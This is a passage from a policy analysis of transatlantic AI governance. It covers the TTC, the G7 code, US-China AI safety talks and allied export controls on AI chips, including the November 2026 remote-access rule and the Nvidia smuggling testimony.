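The TTC worked around this difference by starting with measurement. In December 2022 the two sides published a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI, in which they planned to agree on terms, categorize AI's risks and harms, develop testing tools, and coordinate on standards. This work does not require Congress to pass a law. If a European regulator and an American company define "robust" the same way and test for it the same way, one test can be used to meet both a legal requirement in Europe and a voluntary commitment in the United States.

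The next step was a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies. Gorman described the draft as a bridge to legislation, because companies could start following it before any law took effect. Four months later the G7 published its own voluntary code under the Hiroshima process. It asks developers of advanced AI to test their models before release, report serious incidents and work on labels for AI-generated content. Gorman's description was fair for Europe, where a law followed in 2024, but the US Congress had no comparable bill close to passing.

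Gorman's broader aim was to influence countries that had not yet written their own AI rules. She wanted the United States and the EU to find areas where they could make a "distinct, high-standards democratic offer to third countries". China already had its own offer, with draft rules from April 2023 that would censor chatbots, require providers of generative AI to apply for a security assessment, and hold them responsible for whatever their systems produce. The democratic offer had to differ in what its rules protect, because China and the EU both preferred binding rules and strictness alone would not have set democracies apart from autocracies.

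Her point about free expression therefore deserved more attention than it received. She described how Midjourney, an American image generator, blocked pictures of China's leader Xi Jinping while allowing satire of other politicians. Its chief executive, David Holz, had said that access for people in China mattered more than the ability to make satire. Gorman argued that the TTC and the G7 should not give questions of free expression "a pass" amid concern about deepfakes, biased algorithms and human extinction.

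The Midjourney case fits badly into a system of risk tiers. An image generator that refuses to draw Xi is not dangerous by the AI Act's standards, and nobody outside China ordered the company to refuse. Gorman did not propose a specific rule, and a good one is hard to write. An American law that forced a company to permit satire would raise a free-speech problem. Allies could more easily require companies to disclose which political subjects their systems refuse, so that users and journalists can judge the list.

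### What happened to the forums

The TTC, which had ten working groups, held its sixth ministerial meeting in Belgium in April 2024, the last under President Biden. In 2025 Washington and Brussels clashed over European digital rules and their effect on American companies, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Year of GMF Technology in Review*. Gorman's team did not mention the TTC in that review, but did describe the State Department's first public event on technology diplomacy in Europe under the new administration, a session in Barcelona called "A Tech Alliance?"

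The United States turned to separate deals. In autumn 2025 it signed Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and South Korea covering AI, 6G and biotechnology, according to the November 2025 issue of the German Marshall Fund's *TransatlanTech Insider*. In December Britain joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains. In a hostile opinion piece, *Pax Silica*, Howell (2026) complained that Britain had apparently signed without a debate in Parliament. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined early in 2026. Neither is a democracy, so Pax Silica is an alliance of useful suppliers and investors, whereas the D10 was conceived as a group of democracies.

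The G7 code remained in place, and in 2025 the OECD opened a system for companies to report how they follow it. But the leaders' interest had shifted by their June 2025 summit in Canada, where their AI statement was mostly about helping businesses and governments adopt AI.

On 19 November 2026, President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026). Taken at face value, his statement rules out the kind of common offer Gorman had in mind.

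In practice, the United States and Europe were closer than Trump's statement suggests. His administration had set up a review of advanced models before their release, which Dylan Welch of the German Marshall Fund called "strident, if nominally" voluntary. Europe, meanwhile, was loosening its rules. In November 2025, the European Commission published a package that would delay enforcement of the AI Act's high-risk provisions until late 2027 and let companies train AI on more kinds of personal data without asking for consent. But the two acted separately and for their own reasons, so other countries still had two different democratic models to choose from.

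### Gorman's position since 2025

Gorman still supported alliances after the TTC faded, but she put more weight on narrower projects. In the German Marshall Fund's *TransatlanTech Insider* for September 2025, she and her colleague Alexandra Pugh wrote that new industrial agendas "may reorient the alliance". One of their examples was the US government's purchase of about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. A government that owns part of a national champion has another reason to favour it over an ally's company.

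In Brussels that October, she therefore recommended joint work on technologies at the "pre-competitive stage", when companies are not yet selling rival products, and singled out quantum technology. She and Pugh developed this idea in "Entangled Interests in Quantum Technologies", a chapter summarised in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Animates Transatlantic Ties*. They argued that the United States, Europe and Japan should resist the trend towards self-sufficiency and coordinate their standards and economic security measures for quantum technologies. This is a sensible lesson from 5G, where allies began to coordinate after Huawei had already won much of the market. It is less useful for AI, where companies already sell rival products.

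On AI, she talked more about adoption. At a forum for the United States, Europe and Japan, she discussed how countries could combine their strengths in the "AI stack", the layers from chips and data centres up to models and applications. She also spoke at a US mission event in Geneva, "Deploying AI: Growth, Innovation, and the U.S. AI Stack", where she continued her earlier work by discussing responsible development and democratic approaches to AI. The event's title reflected the administration's interest in exporting American technology. In her 2023 testimony, she envisaged Europe helping to design what would be offered to third countries, but under an American export programme Europe is more likely to be a customer.

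Gorman still supported regulation. In a 2026 interview with the German broadcaster DW, she said most governments had not enacted meaningful "guardrails" for AI. She acknowledged that OpenAI, Anthropic and officials in Brussels might want different guardrails, but saw "large-scale agreement" that some were necessary. Experts and the public may agree on this, but it was harder to say that governments did six months later, after Trump's remarks.

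In spring 2026, her programme at the German Marshall Fund also brought ten members of the European Parliament, from nine countries, to Washington, Virginia and Massachusetts. They and their American counterparts found shared interests in children's safety and in "redlines", limits that AI should never cross. State lawmakers from Massachusetts, Utah and Virginia had already visited Europe. Such visits cannot produce a common rule by themselves, but American states do pass technology laws, so European legislators may make more progress with state lawmakers than with the White House.

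### Does AI safety also need talks with Beijing?

An alliance of democracies leaves out China, one of the two countries that build the most advanced AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that the United States and China can reduce AI's risks while competing over it, if they keep their goals modest. Free expression and surveillance are natural subjects for an alliance because its members disagree with Beijing about them. But an AI system that escapes its developers' control endangers both sides, and a rule that binds only democracies would not cover Chinese models.

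Welch called for channels to Beijing on the eve of a September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi in Washington. The argument is his own, and none of the seven recommendations in Gorman's 2023 testimony concerns talks with Beijing. Welch expected little from the summit itself. Earlier talks had mostly led to frustration, and the two countries had different priorities, politics and business models. By then, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, had called for slower development of frontier AI. Trump rejected the idea, writing that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" As long as both governments believe that, neither has much reason to slow down without some assurance that the other will too.

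The United States and China had already agreed to set up an official AI dialogue after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, which would end a two-year freeze (aisafetychina, 2026, *China-US launch AI dialogue*). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, reported that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for a line to report AI incidents. In November, Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) described both the dialogue and that emergency channel as moving forward.

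Semafor reported in May that some American critics thought talks with China could backfire, and that even supporters were wary of trusting it. How much trust the talks need depends on their subject. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said their purpose was to keep advanced models away from "nonstate actors", such as terrorists or criminals. Both governments would lose if such a group obtained a dangerous model, so each has a reason to cooperate even if it distrusts the other. A promise to slow training would be much harder, because each side would need a way to check that the other was keeping it.

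Talks between Washington and Beijing also leave out America's allies. An incident hotline between the two governments would not by itself warn Tokyo or Brussels that a model had escaped, even if the model was attacking computers there. Allies would need their own arrangement with Washington to get such warnings, and a body like the US-EU Trade and Technology Council (TTC) would be an obvious place to make one.

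## Why does Gorman want export controls to be joint?

An American ban on selling a machine to China achieves little if a company in another country will sell China the same machine. Gorman applied this point to AI and other new technologies in her January 2024 *Written Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. She asked Congress to take export controls and investment screening as seriously as military power, giving them their own doctrine, budget and war games.

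### Why the older controls no longer fit

Governments designed many export controls to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The controls aimed to keep dual-use goods, which have civilian and military applications, in civilian hands. This works fairly well for uranium. It becomes usable in a bomb only above a certain level of enrichment, so governments can set a threshold and watch for anyone who crosses it.

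AI has no clear line between civilian and military use. Gorman pointed out that the computing power behind a language model can also serve drone swarms or mass surveillance, and compared AI to the internal combustion engine, which has no clear line either. American rules for AI chips do set a threshold, but it is based on how powerful a chip is, regardless of who uses it. The rules can therefore block a sale to a Chinese hospital as well as one to the army, which makes them more expensive for chip companies and harder to justify to allies.

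Gorman thought China's policy of "military-civil fusion" had undermined the trust that governments could once place in civilian buyers, because the state deliberately shares talent, research and infrastructure between companies and the armed forces. Her source, a Pentagon summary of the policy's aims, supports her claim that technology sold to a civilian buyer may reach the military, but it does not show how often this happens.

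Her last reason is that some of the harms are not military, such as repression within China or other countries' dependence on Chinese supplies. Her best example is the Chinese genetics company BGI. In 2012, the American officials who review foreign takeovers allowed it to buy the Californian company Complete Genomics. The United States later put several BGI affiliates on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, partly because their collection of genetic data could help Chinese surveillance. Gorman called the affair "a complete failure of imagination".

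The worry about dependence also makes agreement harder. Allies can usually agree that a missile part is dangerous, but dependence is a matter of degree, and a European government could raise the same worry about American cloud companies.

### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the United States restricted China's access to the most advanced chips and the tools for making them. It also limited how Americans could help Chinese chipmakers. Some of the rules also apply to goods made abroad, because the Foreign Direct Product Rule lets the United States control a foreign-made item if its maker used American technology or software.

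American controls alone could not cover the whole supply chain. The Dutch company ASML leads the world in lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and Japan is another major supplier of chipmaking equipment. In *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge* (2026), Robert Rogowsky, a former chief economist of the US International Trade Commission, describes how Washington acted without its allies' prior agreement, then reached an informal understanding with the Netherlands and Japan in January 2023. The three governments did not publish the terms. The Netherlands announced new restrictions in March, and by July Japan had announced controls on 23 types of chipmaking tools.

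Germany did not enact similar controls, although its companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with optical and laser technology. Even if the Dutch rules stopped ASML from shipping a finished machine, a Chinese company could still buy German parts to build its own. Washington also worried about this and pressed European countries to control the components as well, according to Calcara and Meyers (2026) in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE and the Atlantic Council.

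Gorman calls the danger backfilling, meaning that a foreign competitor takes over sales that a country's own firms lose because of its export controls. She conceded that the United States, acting alone, risked "shooting itself in the foot". Its companies would lose customers while China got what it wanted from other suppliers. How quickly that happens depends on American companies' share of the market.

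Gorman's evidence for backfilling was thin, since she cited two business groups, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the National Foreign Trade Council, whose members lose money when Washington restricts exports. The German gap is a somewhat different problem because Zeiss would be helping a new Chinese competitor rather than replacing an American seller.

Calcara and Meyers describe a dispute that fits the idea better. American officials could point out that ASML was earning a growing share of its revenue from China. Some European policymakers suspected that the controls were meant to favour American toolmakers, some of which regularly received export licences while the Dutch government held ASML back. This suggests that allies need to agree on licensing as well as on a list of controlled goods, because two governments can list the same machine and one can still approve sales that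 the other refuses.

The order of events also complicates Gorman's case. The Dutch and Japanese controls came after the United States had acted alone, and waiting for an agreement might have produced nothing. Unilateral action can start a joint policy, though it leaves allies feeling they had little choice.

Gorman identified another "glaring loophole" that no ban on shipments could close. A Chinese company does not need to import chips if it can rent the same computing power from a data centre abroad. She also warned that smuggling could weaken the controls.

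### The proposed successor to Wassenaar

Governments already had a forum for dual-use export controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement. Gorman called it a Cold War-era regime, although it dates from 1996, and considered it inadequate for technologies now used throughout society. Its decisions also require unanimity, and Russia is a member. Calcara and Meyers describe it as inactive since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

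Gorman proposed a new multilateral regime for critical and emerging technologies that would give strong weight to human rights abuses. She said few allied systems considered such abuses, and many could not yet control exports based on who would use them. European law already allowed more than this suggests. Rogowsky explains that an EU country may add its own controls for reasons of security or human rights, and that others may then require licences for the same items. Spain added such controls on quantum computing in May 2023, and the Netherlands and France followed in 2024.

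Gorman did not explain who would join the new regime or how it would make decisions. If every member had a veto, it could stall as Wassenaar did. If a majority could decide, Germany might have to stop a German company's sales after losing a vote. Rogowsky's proposal, a "Tech Control Alliance" with common lists and shared licensing data, would at least let each member see whether others were approving sales it had refused.

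The rest of Gorman's plan is more detailed:

- **Shared analysis:** A new American centre would forecast technologies, run economic war games and estimate whether China could soon make a restricted product itself. Allies would do similar work together through the TTC and the Quad.
- **Outbound investment screening:** Governments would review their own investors' money going into sensitive technology abroad. At a minimum, they would restrict private investment in companies on American blacklists.
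- **Help for allies:** The Commerce Department would advise other governments on setting up export controls.
- **Enforcement:** Congress would give the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) more money and better software for tracing shell companies. Makers of controlled hardware could build in location tags.

Without outbound screening, an American fund could finance a Chinese company that makes substitutes for the restricted tools. President Biden ordered a screening programme for semiconductors, AI and quantum computing in August 2023. In January 2025 the European Commission asked EU countries to review their companies' investments in the same three fields. The request was not binding, but it moved Europe towards what Gorman had recommended a year earlier.

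### Did an American law change Europe?

Gorman's model for helping allies was FIRRMA, a 2018 law that expanded the US government's power to review foreign investment in American companies. The law set up a formal way to share information with allies. The Treasury also offered technical help to countries that wanted to build their own screening systems, and investors from countries with strong systems could get a lighter US review.

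Gorman called the process "a resounding success", though incomplete. She cited the increase in EU countries with screening mechanisms, from 11 in 2017 to 21 by October 2023.

The American law probably caused only part of this increase. Chinese purchases of technology companies had already alarmed Germany, France and Italy when the European Commission proposed an EU screening framework in September 2017, almost a year before Congress passed FIRRMA. The promise of lighter review is an even less likely cause. When Gorman testified, the Treasury had granted that status only to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, none of which is in the EU. American advice and shared intelligence may still have helped governments that had already decided to act. The figures also count laws without measuring how strictly governments apply them.

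Even if FIRRMA deserved most of the credit, its success might not carry over to export controls. A country that screens foreign investment protects its own companies and gets most of the benefit. Export controls make a country's own companies give up sales, while every ally shares the security benefit. Each government therefore has an incentive to let others bear the cost, and technical advice does not remove that incentive.

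### Allied pressure and legal powers

The Biden administration used pressure as well as advice. According to Calcara and Meyers, it reportedly proposed applying the Foreign Direct Product Rule to the Netherlands unless the Dutch tightened their limits on exports to China. Its last major chip policy, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced AI chips with few limits, but some EU countries, including Poland, Greece, Portugal and the three Baltic states, faced stricter licensing. The tiers supposedly reflected how well each country could prevent smuggling. European leaders feared that the tiers would split the EU's single market.

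Calcara and Meyers conclude that both the Biden and Trump administrations gave allies too little say, but also fault European governments for failing to agree on China. Some EU countries have declared that "the Commission has no role to play" in export controls, so the United States has to negotiate with national governments that have different laws and different industries to protect.

Rogowsky finds similar divisions elsewhere. Dutch officials disliked that the Netherlands was the only EU country openly restricting China, because Beijing could single it out for retaliation. Germany wanted countries such as India to take part so that the controls would not look like a Western project, but India resists any Western "club" that might limit its own technology. South Korea complained that sudden American rule changes create uncertainty.

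Allies can adopt joint export controls when they agree on the threat. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States and the EU quickly drew up a common list of restricted goods, including microelectronics and machine tools. Gorman's plan focuses on allies' lack of staff, laws and information, but the contrast between controls on Russia and controls on China suggests that allies' interests matter more. Shared analysis might change how a government sees its interests, but it is less likely to persuade a government whose main exporters depend on China.

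### What the United States did in 2025

The second Trump administration first tightened the controls. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier limits. It lifted the ban that summer in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds. In December Trump said that Nvidia could also, for a 25 per cent fee, sell the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20 by the measure American regulators use. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the head of BIS pressed staff to approve those sales faster.

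These decisions weakened the American argument for joint controls. Washington cannot easily ask the Dutch government to give up ASML's Chinese sales for the sake of security while taking a share of Nvidia's. Calcara and Meyers report that European leaders worry that any part of American policy could change in a deal with Beijing.

Another reversal that autumn supports Gorman's argument more directly. In September, the administration extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by a listed one. China responded by restricting rare earth exports, which hurt manufacturers in Europe too. In October, Trump and Xi agreed to suspend both measures for a year. European companies had suffered because of an American decision, and their governments had no part in the settlement.

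Supporters of looser controls say that selling to China keeps it dependent on American technology and funds American companies' research. They can point to Huawei's 2023 phone, the Mate 60 Pro, which contained an advanced chip that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC made without ASML's best machines. This objection is harder for Gorman to answer than backfilling, because joint controls give China more reason to build its own industry. But in 2025 Beijing told large technology companies to stop buying the H20 even though Washington allowed its sale, so access to American chips did not keep China from seeking independence. Calcara and Meyers think it is impossible to know how China would have developed without the controls.

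### The rules of November 2026 and the evidence on smuggling

The United States moved to close the cloud loophole almost three years after Gorman's testimony. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, explains the rule that took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to roughly 750 H200 chips. It applies worldwide and counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work between buildings. The rule also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had stopped enforcing in 2025.

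Washington again acted through its own law. BIS (2026) announced the rule as a way to protect American technology in third countries and mentioned no matching measures by allies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Its exemption for qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States does not cover European or Japanese companies operating in the same countries. That is likely to strengthen the suspicion that American controls also serve American industry.

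Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. Lawmakers were investigating whether Nvidia's chips had reached China through intermediaries, including Singapore-based Megaspeed. On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026). He had never before acknowledged smuggling to China (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026).

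Huang's admission supports Gorman's 2024 warning, especially since he had a commercial reason to play the problem down, but it does not establish the scale of the problem. Senators pressed him on how many chips had reached China, because a few thousand would be a nuisance while several hundred thousand could supply a leading AI company. Huang maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and described Fleet Intelligence, software Nvidia had developed to help detect it. Gorman's location tags would serve a similar purpose, but some critics fear that mandatory tracking would push foreign buyers away from American technology.

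Stopping smuggling also requires different partners than preventing backfilling, which depends on the Netherlands, Japan and Germany because they make equipment that China wants. Chips pass through Singapore and Malaysia, so Washington needs access to their customs records and company registers whether or not they would join an alliance of democracies. In October 2025 Malaysia signed a trade agreement in which it promised to align with American export controls and keep its companies from backfilling. Thirteen months later, the United States put Malaysia on the list of countries that need a licence.
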